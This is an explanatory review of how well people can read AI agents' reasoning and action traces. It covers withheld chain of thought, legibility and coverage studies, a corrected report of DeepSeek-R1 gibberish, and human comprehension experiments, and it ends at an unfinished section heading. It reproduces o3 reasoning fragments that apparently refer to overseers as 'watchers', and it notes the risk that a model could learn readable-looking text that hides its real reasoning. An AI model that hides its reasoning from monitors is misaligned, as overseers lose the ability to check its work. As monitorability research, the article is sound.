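# Reading the long reasoning and action traces of AI agents: what people can follow and what they cannot

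## What a long agent trace contains and how much of it a reader is shown

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser, so it can work through a task over many steps. Coding agents, which write and repair software, are among the most widely used. Every run produces an agent trace, which is an ordered record of the instructions, the reasoning text the model generated, the actions it requested, the results of those actions, and the agent's final report. Some researchers call a trace a "trajectory" or "transcript."

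Programmers read traces to find out why a run failed or what happened to a file. Safety researchers read them to judge whether the system was working as intended, and "monitorability" is the usual name for how well an observer can tell this from the available evidence. Even a readable trace may not be enough to answer these questions, because the provider may have withheld the passage that matters, or the passage may be in fluent English but have had no bearing on what the agent did next.

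### The agent loop

A run starts with an instruction, say "fix the failing test". Software around the model sends it the instruction, along with standing rules and a list of available tools. The model generates some reasoning and then a tool call, which is a structured request such as "open the file parser.py". The model cannot open the file itself, so generation stops and the software opens it. The software then adds the contents to the conversation as a tool result and sends the conversation back to the model, which generates more reasoning and another call. This repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool call, and that answer is the final report.

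In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded this loop in their own daily work at the University of Washington with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They define a step as one call to the model plus any tool calls it produces. In their data, 88% of model calls responded to a tool result and the rest to a person, so most of a trace is an exchange between the model and its tools.

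The median step generated 214 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) on top of roughly 119,000 tokens of earlier conversation. Histories that long eventually reach the model's memory limit, and context compaction then replaces the earlier part with a summary. This happened at least once in 9.7% of sessions and is one reason long runs are hard to follow.

### Which layers reach the reader

| Layer | What it contains | Who can read it |
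|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | The text a model generates for itself before it acts or answers, unedited | The provider; for downloadable models, whoever runs them |
| Reasoning summary | A shorter text written from the raw chain of thought | Users, usually only after switching it on |
| Encrypted reasoning | The reasoning in a form the user's software stores and sends back | The provider |
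| Progress updates | Short notes to the person watching | Users, on some models and settings |
| Tool calls and tool results | The requested actions with their details, and what came back | Anyone with the session log |
| Compaction summary | A stand-in for the earlier part of a long run | The model; a user's access depends on the product |
| Final report | The agent's account of what it did | The user |

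Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold the raw chain of thought of their commercial models. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide for its Claude models, lists several display options, none of which returns it. OpenAI tells developers that it does not expose the raw reasoning tokens, and Google's *Gemini thinking* offers only summaries. The companies can still send the reasoning to the user's machine in encrypted form, because the model needs it to continue from where it stopped. The user's software stores it without decrypting it and returns it with the next request.

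A user can have a whole session saved on disk and be unable to read part of it. Zhu and colleagues report that the logs of both Claude Code and Codex store messages, tool calls and tool results as plain text, but the reasoning is encrypted. *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* recounts how one Claude Code user discovered this. Codex counts reasoning tokens separately, and in the TraceLab data they make up 36.8 million of the 90.1 million tokens its models generated, or about 41%.

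The length of the hidden reasoning is often easier to get than its text. OpenAI and Google both report how many reasoning tokens a response used. In one example in Google Cloud's *Thinking*, a model uses 886 reasoning tokens to solve x² + 4x + 4 = 0.

Even summaries are usually off by default. Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, return an empty thinking field unless the developer changes a setting. OpenAI includes a summary only on request, and for its latest models it may first require the customer to verify its organisation. Google's API returns only the final output by default. Google's Agent Studio console does show summaries by default, but Google Cloud describes them as "the full thinking process" in one place and as a summarised version in another, so a label on the screen is weak evidence of which one a reader is seeing.

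Users can easily mistake a summary of a model's reasoning for the reasoning itself. OpenAI's example summary, for a question about the capital of France, is written in the first person and reads like someone thinking aloud, considering a hint of the city's charm before settling on a direct answer. Anthropic says that a different model writes its summaries and that the reasoning model never receives them, so the agent was not working from the words the user sees. Anthropic also says that summarisation preserves the key ideas. That may well be true, but users can't check it because they don't have the original reasoning.

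Some models also write notes that, unlike their raw reasoning, are meant for the person watching. Anthropic's "progress updates" are a sentence or two before a tool call about what the model has found and what comes next. OpenAI has a similar category, "commentary", which keeps intermediate messages apart from the final answer. Anthropic's models write fewer progress updates at higher effort settings and in long chains of tool calls, where a reader could most use them. When reasoning summaries are switched on, progress updates arrive in the same format, with nothing to tell the two apart.

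Anthropic, at least, began withholding its models' full thinking fairly recently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic says it does this to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, from the period of its o3 and o4-mini models, cites safety as the reason for withholding reasoning.

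Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the exception. Developers who run OpenAI's gpt-oss models get the raw reasoning text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises them not to show it to end users, since it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's instructions to the model.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compares the reasoning traces of 12 open models. It leaves out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their interfaces supply only summaries of the reasoning. Outsiders who want to study raw reasoning mostly have to use open models too, and it is uncertain how far their findings apply to the strongest commercial models.

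The record of actions is much more complete. Claude Code and Codex log each tool call with its exact arguments, each result as raw text, and a time for every event. Other readers may get less than the person who ran the agent. To protect privacy, Zhu and colleagues removed the user messages and the text of tool inputs and outputs from their public dataset. The dataset still shows when an agent called a tool and how many characters the removed text contained.

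### How long traces get

CoderForge-Preview, a public collection of coding agents' attempts at software-engineering tasks, contains 413,278 traces averaging about 111 messages each. A tool call and its result are separate messages, so an average trace has roughly fifty turns of the agent's loop.

TraceLab covers 4,265 sessions from 43 developers, with 357,161 steps and 432,510 tool calls. A session can contain many requests, so its length is not directly comparable with that of a CoderForge trace. The median session had 25 tool calls, the mean was 101, and the 99th percentile was 1,438. The time the agent spent on a single request was similarly skewed, with a median of about 38 seconds and a 99th percentile of nearly 44 minutes. A patient person could read the typical session in full, but could not be expected to routinely read a 1,400-call session line by line.

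About three quarters of the tool calls were shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system that can run a build, a test or almost anything else. File edits made up another 11%, and file reads and searches 9%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these proportions reflect one research group's projects and habits. An agent booking travel or answering customers would make a different mix of calls.

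### How models learn to reason, and how researchers grade the text

A training method called reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards gives much of the reasoning text in these traces its form. Given a task *x*, the model generates reasoning *z* and then an answer *y*. A program checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running tests, and returns a reward *r*(*x*, *y*), which in the simplest case is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training then adjusts the model to raise the average reward over many attempts.

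The reasoning *z* does not appear in the reward. A passage of reasoning is reinforced only because it belongs to a successful attempt, whether or not it contributed to the success, and explaining a step clearly does not increase the reward. Roytburg and colleagues describe reasoning traces as "optimized largely for one objective: final answer correctness". The qualifier "largely" is needed because developers can add other rewards, for instance for brevity or style. The basic method does not make the text unreadable, but it also does not reward the model for keeping the text readable or for writing down steps that only a human reader would need.

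Roytburg and colleagues had 84,396 traces, far too many for people to grade, so they used a second model as a judge for one of their measures. A judge model receives a piece of text and a rubric (written scoring instructions) and returns a label or a score. Here the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, went through each trace and identified the steps where the reasoning reversed or switched strategy. The researchers validated the measure by hand.

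Using an AI judge to decide whether people can follow a text is risky. Roytburg and colleagues point to earlier work that defined legibility as whether a human can read and follow the reasoning, and then had an AI judge estimate it. A strong model might follow a passage that most people can't, or rate a passage as hard to follow when most people would understand it. Until someone compares the judge's scores with those of human readers, the scores are mainly evidence of how another model reads the text.

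### A constructed trace, and six questions about it

The trace below is invented. An agent has the instruction to fix a failing date test in a small software project.

1. In its reasoning, the agent states a plan: read the test, find the cause, repair it.
2. It opens the test file.
3. It opens the parser, the code that turns written dates into a form the program can use.
4. It generates a garbled passage of reasoning: "offset strip then Z naive, utc utc hold, parser side ok go".
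5. It edits the parser.
6. It runs the tests and one fails.
7. It edits the parser again, with no stated reason.
8. It reports that it has fixed a time-zone bug.

The agent doesn't run the tests after the second edit, so the trace doesn't show whether they now pass. If this agent ran on a commercial model with default settings, the user's copy would omit steps 1 and 4. With summaries switched on, a summary might replace step 4, quite possibly with a smooth sentence about time zones, and the user would never learn that the original was garbled.

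A reader can ask six questions about any step in such a record. The answers can differ for the same step, so a single verdict of "readable" or "unreadable" is not very useful.

- Can the reader see it? The provider can see step 4. The user may get an empty field.
- Can the reader make sense of the text? This is legibility, and step 4 does badly on it even for someone who has the raw words.
- Does the reader understand it correctly? Comprehension means that the reader's account of what happened is right, and a feeling of clarity is no guarantee. Someone who reads the report in step 8 and concludes that the tests passed has understood every word and got the run wrong.
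- Is it recognisable as a familiar behaviour? Steps 3 and 5 together are a case of opening a file before editing it. An observer can define that pattern and count it without any reasoning text at all.
- Did it affect what the agent did later? Opening the test in step 2 looks sensible. If the agent would have gone on in exactly the same way without it, the step was not causally relevant.
- Are the stated reasons the ones that produced the behaviour? This is faithfulness. Step 8 mentions a time-zone bug, which may be what drove the edits or may be a plausible story that the model generated afterwards. For step 7 the agent gave no reason at the time, so there is only the later report to test.

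## Whether the reasoning text can be read

The garbled fourth step in the date-test trace is invented, but real models have produced text like it. It is hard to establish how often they do so, because researchers have defined legibility in several ways and a widely discussed study of unreadable reasoning turned out to have a technical fault.

### Legibility and coverage

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) distinguish legibility from coverage. Legibility is whether a human can read and follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to arrive at the model's answer. A judge model scores each from 0 to 4, assuming that the reader is the person who asked the question and has no translator or other aid. Muddled reasoning can still get full marks for legibility if the reader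 can follow it.

The judge's instructions include worked examples about a right triangle with legs of length 3 and 4. The question is in English, and in every row below the model gives the correct answer, 5.

| Reasoning text | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |
| A complete derivation in German | 0 | 4 |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5." | 4 | 2 |
| All the arithmetic, with no mention of Pythagoras | 4 | 3 |
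| A daydream about clouds shaped like the numbers | 2 | 2 |
| A complete derivation, then a wrong turn into an invented "law of triangles" | 4 | 4 |

An English speaker would need a translation to follow the German derivation, but the translation would include every step. The sentence about the square root of 25 doesn't explain where the 25 came from, even though anyone can read it.

The date-test trace can show the same split between legibility and coverage. "Offset strip then Z naive, utc utc hold, parser side ok go" is barely legible, but its coverage is decent because a programmer might work out the diagnosis from it. The parser strips the time-zone offset, so a time ending in Z (the mark for UTC, the world's reference time) ends up with no time zone, and the fix belongs in the parser. If the agent had instead generated "The test fails because of how the code handles dates, so I will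 fix the parser," the trace would be clear but would leave out the diagnosis. The fluent version would probably mislead more readers, since it gives them no reason to slow down.

Emmons and colleagues tested their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by damaging good traces. They encoded the text, swapped words for nonsense while keeping the grammar, or deleted an important step, and the relevant score fell each time. They then scored five models on hard mathematics, science and puzzle questions. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum, and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. No trace scored below 2 for legibility. However, the judge found that DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese and that GPT-OSS-120B sometimes gave a solution that did not appear in its reasoning.

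These scores are very high, but they come with two conditions. First, Emmons and colleagues graded only traces that ended in a correct answer, because a model tends to write worse reasoning when a problem is too hard for it, and they wanted to measure transparency separately from ability. Programmers often open a trace because the run has failed, and the study leaves those traces out. Second, the judge reads graduate-level science far better than most people do. The researchers acknowledge that its ability implicitly determines which steps a trace can skip without losing marks.

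### A study of unreadable reasoning, and its correction

Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, also from October 2025, reported much less encouraging results. Jose gave 14 models questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, and had a judge model grade how illegible their reasoning was. Ten of the 14 were reasoning models, and all of those except Anthropic's Claude models sometimes wrote illegible reasoning before returning to readable text for the answer. The reasoning was usually legible at the start of a trace and much less so later on. Harder questions led to more illegible text, even after adjusting for length.

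One DeepSeek-R1 trace on a chemistry question starts as ordinary thinking aloud but gradually becomes garbled. Its conclusion is that the number of products "is PHÂN Laoboot Answer is" 2.

R1 is an open-weight model, so many companies can host it. Jose used it through OpenRouter, which passes requests to hosting companies, in this case Targon. A researcher who posts as nostalgebraist suspected that Targon was badly configured. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on the same 100 questions, three times each, using a different host, Novita.

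| DeepSeek-R1 | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Novita's answers were also better than Targon's (bottom two rows), which makes it harder to argue that Novita was the host with the faulty copy. The difference was clearest on questions where Targon's traces averaged 7 or more for illegibility. On those questions, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, against 48% of Novita's. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so there is no official version to compare either host with.

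Jose called the argument "pretty convincing" and accepted that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also mentioned feedback that the judge had given inflated scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. In an earlier reply, quoted in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Jose had noted that a low temperature (which makes a model's choice of words less random) reduces illegible text too. So illegibility that seems to come from the model can partly come from the machine and settings used to run it.

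The claim that R1 often reasons in gibberish should be dropped. The claim about the other open models may still hold, because Jose thinks, though not confidently, that the results for the Qwen family depend less on the host. The exception for Claude also needs a caveat. The Claude 4 models return only summaries of their reasoning, so the judge may have graded summaries for any of them in the set.

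### Whether the unreadable text does anything

Jose also tested whether illegible passages helped QwQ, one of the Qwen team's reasoning models, answer correctly. The judge scored each trace in chunks. Jose cut the trace at the first chunk scoring 6 or more, gave the readable beginning to another copy of QwQ as if it were that copy's own reasoning, and forced an immediate answer. Incorrect answers rose by 36%.

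The paper's abstract gives a different figure, a 53% fall in accuracy. The two are compatible if both are relative changes. A model that went from 40 right answers in 100 to 19 would lose about 53% of its right answers and gain 35% more wrong ones. (Those counts are only an illustration.)

The test shows that the removed text contained something useful, but not that the illegible words were the useful part. The cut removes everything after a certain point, including any sensible sums scattered among the nonsense words. If a trace reads "43 plus 29, lantern lantern, 72", a model that loses the whole passage loses the 72 as well. Testing whether the illegible words were useful would require removing only those words.

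In a second experiment, Jose sampled QwQ 100 times on each question and tested whether more legible traces were more likely to reach the right answer. They were on some questions but not on others, and the average correlation was close to zero (r = 0.061). Illegible reasoning therefore gave QwQ no general advantage over legible reasoning. It might still be better than no reasoning, which this experiment did not test.

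### Why the text goes wrong

Jose considered three explanations for the unreadable text. It may be noise from an unstable training process. It may consist of words that training reinforced only because they appeared in successful attempts, and that the model now uses as cues even though they contain no reasoning. Or the model may be reasoning in a dense private shorthand.

The most worrying of these explanations is that the illegible text carries compressed meaning. If it were a more powerful way of thinking, it should lead to better answers, but QwQ's illegible traces did no better than its legible ones. Jose favoured the leftovers explanation, which fits both experiments because removing the text hurts performance but having it gives no advantage. However, the truncation test can't separate the effect of the odd words from that of the sensible words around them, so the evidence for leftovers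 over plain noise is weak. The R1 re-run also points to a more mundane explanation that Jose hadn't listed, a badly configured host.

A third-party host can't have caused the strange text in the samples from OpenAI's o3, because they come from a paper by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. One passage contains "But we may produce disclaim disclaim vantage" and later "Provide disclaim disclaim watchers". Unlike R1's strange text, this passage uses ordinary English words and keeps repeating the same few. In other o3 traces, "watchers" refers to the people overseeing the model, so a reader who had seen those traces could suspect that this passage was about them too. That is modest evidence that "watchers" has a stable private meaning, but the meaning of "disclaim" is much less clear.

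### What a weaker reader can do with a trace

Roytburg and colleagues test a trace by having a weaker model continue it, rather than by asking a judge for an opinion. The weaker model receives a problem and the first x% of a stronger model's reasoning, and tries to finish. It should start succeeding early if the stronger model wrote its steps out, but will be stuck until the excerpt includes the answer if the stronger model skipped straight to it.

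Write μ(x) for the share of problems the weak readers get right after seeing the first x% of a model's traces, and X for the set of cut points (2%, 4% and so on up to 100%). First-order transfer utility is the average over the cut points:

FOTU = (1/|X|) × Σ μ(x), summed over every x in X

Here is a made-up case with only five cut points, at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. With traces from model A, the weak reader's accuracy at those points is 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, which averages 0.50. With traces from model B, it is 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, which averages 0.28. The full traces from both models get the reader to an accuracy of 0.9, but model A's reasoning helps along the way, while model B's is of little use until it has more or less given the answer.

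The 12 open models in the study each answered 7,033 questions from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic section of the American law-school admission test. Two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, read their traces. The more accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility (a correlation of -0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked eleventh in transfer utility. On the mathematics questions, the two small models averaged 35% accuracy with its traces and 60% with those of Kimi-K2-Thinking.

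More accurate models do not always write worse explanations. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 shared third place in accuracy, at 70%, and came first and third in transfer utility. Their traces were long and repetitive, whereas those of GPT-OSS-120B were concise. Longer traces tended to score higher, but the negative correlation between transfer utility and accuracy barely changed (-0.37) after the researchers controlled for length. To check whether traces scored well merely by stating the answer early, they left out every excerpt that already contained the answer, and the ranking was similar.

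Emmons and colleagues' judge gave GPT-OSS-120B's traces 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage, but here they rank second from last. The questions differed, and a rank can exaggerate a small gap. Still, the most likely reason is that a strong judge fills in skipped steps without noticing, while a small model can't fill them in. If so, a coverage score depends on the reader as well as the text.

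The weak readers were also better at checking the mathematics of models with high transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues planted errors in correct traces and asked Phi-3-Mini which traces were sound. The higher a model's transfer utility, the more often Phi-3-Mini was right when it flagged one of that model's traces as wrong (a rank correlation of 0.90). On the science questions, this relationship disappeared after the same control for length. The small models were close to guessing on those questions, presumably because spotting a false claim about chemistry takes knowledge that even a detailed trace doesn't supply.

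All of these readers were language models with between one and seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small by current standards. No person tried to finish a problem from a partial trace, and Roytburg and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation among their limitations. A human expert knows far more than Phi-3-Mini but gets tired, and might well prefer GPT-OSS-120B's short traces to several thousand words of backtracking from Kimi.

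### Whether training pushes models away from ordinary language

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards doesn't reward a model for keeping its reasoning readable. Researchers still disagree about whether this makes reasoning unreadable in practice, and two works from 2026 suggest different answers.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that it does when the task is new to the model. They define language drift as the distance between what people would write in response to a prompt and what the model would write:

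LD(π) = average over prompts x of D( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

P gives the probability that people would produce each combination of reasoning and answer, and π gives the probability that the model would. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and grows without limit as the model's probability for something people do write approaches zero.

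From this they prove three theorems. The first is that reinforcement learning on final answers allows unlimited drift, because the reasoning can change in any way that doesn't make the answers worse. The second is that supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a fixed set of example texts, allows only limited drift, because the reasoning has to stay close to the examples. The third is that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. They infer from this that it may be impossible to keep reasoning readable without losing performance.

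The definition of drift counts answers as well as reasoning, which weakens the inference. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time, and a model reasons in exactly the words people use but gets it wrong only once in a million attempts. Its drift is about 1.06. If the model improves to one error in a trillion, its drift rises to about 2.44, and it keeps rising towards infinity as the error rate approaches zero, even though the reasoning is just as easy to read.

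Sullivan and Koller grant that the drift in their third theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, typical human reasoning leads to the wrong answer, so a model that writes such reasoning and then answers correctly must be using the words in a changed sense. That's a fair point about such a model, but a model could also improve by writing more often the clear, correct argument that people only occasionally find. This also counts as drift, though the reasoning would still be easy to read.

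Their experiments give more direct evidence, though on a small scale. They trained three small models on school-level mathematics problems, each with five runs of reinforcement learning and five of supervised fine-tuning. Three other small models then saw part of a trace, without the question, and guessed what answer the trained model would reach. For Llama and Gemma, the reinforcement-learning traces were harder to follow than the fine-tuning traces, by 0.24 and 0.17 on a summary measure of the difference. For Qwen, the two were almost equal (a difference of 0.02 in the other direction).

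Sullivan and Koller's explanation is that Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma had to discover something new. This is plausible, but it rests on three models and one set of problems. The comparison also favours fine-tuning somewhat, since the fine-tuned models were imitating worked solutions that came with the problems. Llama models from separate reinforcement-learning runs followed one another's traces less well than fine-tuned Llama models did, and the same was true of Gemma. Each run seems to have drifted in its own direction, so practice at reading one model's drifted text might not help with another's.

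Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report nearly the opposite in *Ring-Zero*. They trained Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, a model with a trillion parameters, by reinforcement learning without human-written examples of reasoning. They report that it began to organise its work under headings such as "Step 1" and "Step 2" on its own, and that it also used informal phrases such as "brain fart" and "wing it". On 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a judge model compared its traces with those of four strong rival models and mostly preferred Ring's.

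Training did a good deal to tidy the model's reasoning, so the reasoning did not become readable entirely of its own accord, though no step taught a prose style directly. In the first stage, a penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, which probably also kept its language closer to the ordinary text it had learned from. The researchers then picked out the shortest correct traces, had the model strip the redundant parts, and trained the original model on the result. They also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and its answer between the proper tags. When they tried a looser version of that rule on a smaller model, with 104 billion parameters, it produced endless garbled text after its answers. They also had to design a reward by hand to get the smaller model to structure its reasoning.

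Using a model as the judge is another weakness. Tang and colleagues say that people find Ring's traces easier to follow, but no people took part in the comparison behind this claim, and a judge model may simply give higher scores to traces with headings. Their second test is more persuasive. Two weaker models trained on 100,000 of Ring's traces did better than counterparts trained on 800,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. This suggests that Ring's traces contain steps a weaker model can learn from, which is closer to coverage than to appearance.

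The two works conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Sullivan and Koller prove that this kind of training permits drift, but they say they haven't shown how much occurs in practice. Ring-Zero shows that a strong model's reasoning can be at least well organised after such training, given some pruning and restraint along the way. The DeepSeek team had earlier seen its R1-Zero model mix languages. When training R1, they added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. Keeping reasoning readable does seem to reduce performance, but there is little sign so far that the loss has to be large.

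### Current commercial models

None of these measurements covers the newest commercial models, whose raw reasoning the companies withhold, but outsiders do have samples. Sullivan and Koller reprint one from an evaluation of GPT-5 (August 2025) by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In it, the model writes "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", then the clearer "Now final code steps". They also cite 2026 work by Panfilov and colleagues that found unreadable text in the hidden reasoning of frontier models.

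Anyone who uses Anthropic's models can see a milder version of this problem. Users call the models' clipped, jargon-heavy style "Claudish". For example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means that only owners can merge. A programmer can follow a sentence like that, but a newcomer may not, and several hundred in a row would tire either reader. The problem is common enough that people have built Claudish-to-English translators.

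People disagree about how typical the stranger samples are. In the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant accepts that the weirdness is real but calls the published examples cherry-picked. Another argues that Claude's readable reasoning doesn't prove that models stay readable by default, because Anthropic's training has clearly put pressure on that text. If that is right, Claude shows that a company can keep reasoning readable, but is little evidence of what happens when nobody tries.

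The companies could settle much of this by publishing scores for a random sample of raw traces, including those from failed runs. Emmons and colleagues recommend running their measure before a model is released. They advise against using it as a training target, since the model might learn to produce readable-looking text without writing down the reasoning it relied on.

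## Whether people understand the reasoning they read

Researchers have studied whether people understand reasoning text by asking readers how well they could follow it and how much effort it took, and by testing them with questions that have known answers. Readers can report that they followed a trace well and with little effort, yet do badly on the questions.

A programmer reading the full date-test trace, including the garbled fourth step, wants to know why the final report mentions a time-zone bug. Step 4 mentions UTC, so within a few seconds the programmer feels sure that it is the source.

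Suppose someone deletes only step 4 and has the model write the report again. The new report still mentions time zones. They then restore step 4 and delete the contents of the test file from step 2, which included a comment about time zones. This time the report mentions only a "date bug". The programmer followed the trace easily but picked the wrong step. More careful reading might not have helped, because only re-running the model exposed the mistake.

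### How clear the text feels

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked people to rate four kinds of reasoning text. Each text came with a short list of facts about a person, a question about which facts were true at the same time, and a model's answer. The texts were raw DeepSeek-R1 traces, summaries of those traces in under 100 words, explanations written after the fact, and "correct traces" that a program built by pulling out the relevant facts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries and explanations.

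Each participant saw five examples of one kind and rated them from 1 to 5. The method description lists 100 participants, 25 for each kind, but the paper's introduction lists 125.

| Rating | Raw R1 trace | Summary | After-the-fact explanation | Correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
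| Mental demand (lower is easier) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The researchers call these figures medians, though values such as 4.84 look more like averages. Raw traces had the worst score in every row, but 3.46 is still above the middle of the scale, so readers leaned towards saying they could follow them. The difference in mental demand between raw traces and summaries narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), while the differences in how well people felt they understood were clear.

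In the other half of the study, Bhambri and colleagues trained four small Llama and Qwen models on each kind of text and tested them on new questions. Raw R1 traces gave the best results for three of the four models. The correct traces, which people liked best, were among the worst for training. The researchers conclude that developers should use raw traces to improve models and write separate explanations for people.

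That seems sensible, but the study doesn't show that a model learns better from a trace because it is unpleasant to read. Raw R1 traces are wordy, and the extra worked detail may explain the benefit. The small models that tried to finish problems from partial traces also did well with long, repetitive text.

The ratings in this study are good evidence that raw traces are tiring and that people feel more comfortable with the alternatives. They don't show whether anyone understood the reasoning correctly, because participants didn't have to answer questions about what the model had done.

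### Which step led to which

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, ran a test much like the one the programmer failed. They used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on school-level word problems. To find out whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted only the earlier sentence and had the model rewrite the later one with randomness switched off. A judge model then rated how similar the old and new versions were, and the deleted sentence counted as influential if their meanings clearly differed.

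Participants saw the problem and the reasoning up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Exactly one of the four was influential, and as a hint, participants also saw how the target sentence would begin without it.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. They averaged 29.0%, where guessing would give 25%, and the highest score was 48%. A background in science or technology, familiarity with AI reasoning, and spending longer on a question made no measurable difference. People's expectations of how well they would do did not predict their scores.

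The participants weren't choosing at random, though. On half the questions, at least 50% of them picked the same answer, but those popular answers were right only 40% of the time. Their accuracy averaged 20.9% on Qwen-3's reasoning, which is worse than guessing, and 37.8% on R1's. They seem to have shared an often mistaken idea of how the parts of the text were connected.

In one problem, a man buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. R1 works out a total of $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this question depended on the sentence that calculated the discounted price. It actually depended on the first sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without that sentence, the model went straight to stating the total.

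Missing that is understandable, and the example shows how narrow the test is. In another problem, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20, and the target sentence multiplies 20 by four. Most people chose the sentence that says Charleston has four times as many. That fact is relevant, but the model repeats it just before the target, so deleting the first mention changed nothing. Those readers had understood the arithmetic. A single re-run also can't distinguish a strong influence from a small change that tipped a near-tie between two continuations.

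A score of 29% therefore means that people couldn't tell from reading which sentences the model's next sentence depended on, not that they misunderstood most of the reasoning. They could probably have solved every problem themselves, and may have assumed that the model's sentences depended on one another the way their own would. Anyone who reads a trace to find out why an agent did something needs to be able to identify these dependencies.

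Levy and colleagues chose simple problems so that the mathematics itself wouldn't make the reasoning hard to follow. Results could be better or worse for current commercial models on harder tasks.

### Whether the reasoning helps people catch mistakes

A reader may not care which sentence led to which as long as the trace helps them spot a wrong answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether it does in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough to engage with the explanations but probably not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each condition had 25 participants.

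| Shown with the answer | Judgements that were right | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 60.9% | 53% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 75.0% | 58% |
| Raw trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 47% |

(The last column follows from the other two, since half the answers were wrong.)

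Guessing would give 50%, so nobody did very well. Palod and colleagues conclude that raw traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that both increase false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

The study's figures don't support the claim about false trust. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw only the answer, and was 41.9% with the raw trace. The researchers attribute the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge, but that limit applied in every condition. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who read the raw trace accepted many more correct answers and about as many wrong ones. This would be a modest benefit, but with about 200 judgements per condition, a difference of six or seven points in accuracy could easily be chance.

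Participants also rated raw traces and summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, even though only those two texts came from the model's reasoning. The others were arguments that a different model wrote afterwards.

Two more studies planted errors in the reasoning and checked whether people noticed. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats and showed the solutions to 50 people. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. With the preferred formats, they also more often saw errors in sound reasoning, and they had high trust in the solutions but were not very willing to check them. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps. The researchers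 had also requested the formats, so the solutions may look quite different from GPT-5's hidden reasoning.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who trusted and agreed with a model more also detected fewer errors in its reasoning. This may be because people who see no error have little reason for distrust, rather than because trust made them miss errors. People missed the error and still reported high trust or agreement in 27.5% of trials where the reasoning left something out, compared with 14.5% where it contained a contradiction. Readers can see a contradiction in the text, but they have to work out that a step is missing and may well fill it in without realising.

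### Why summaries feel clearer

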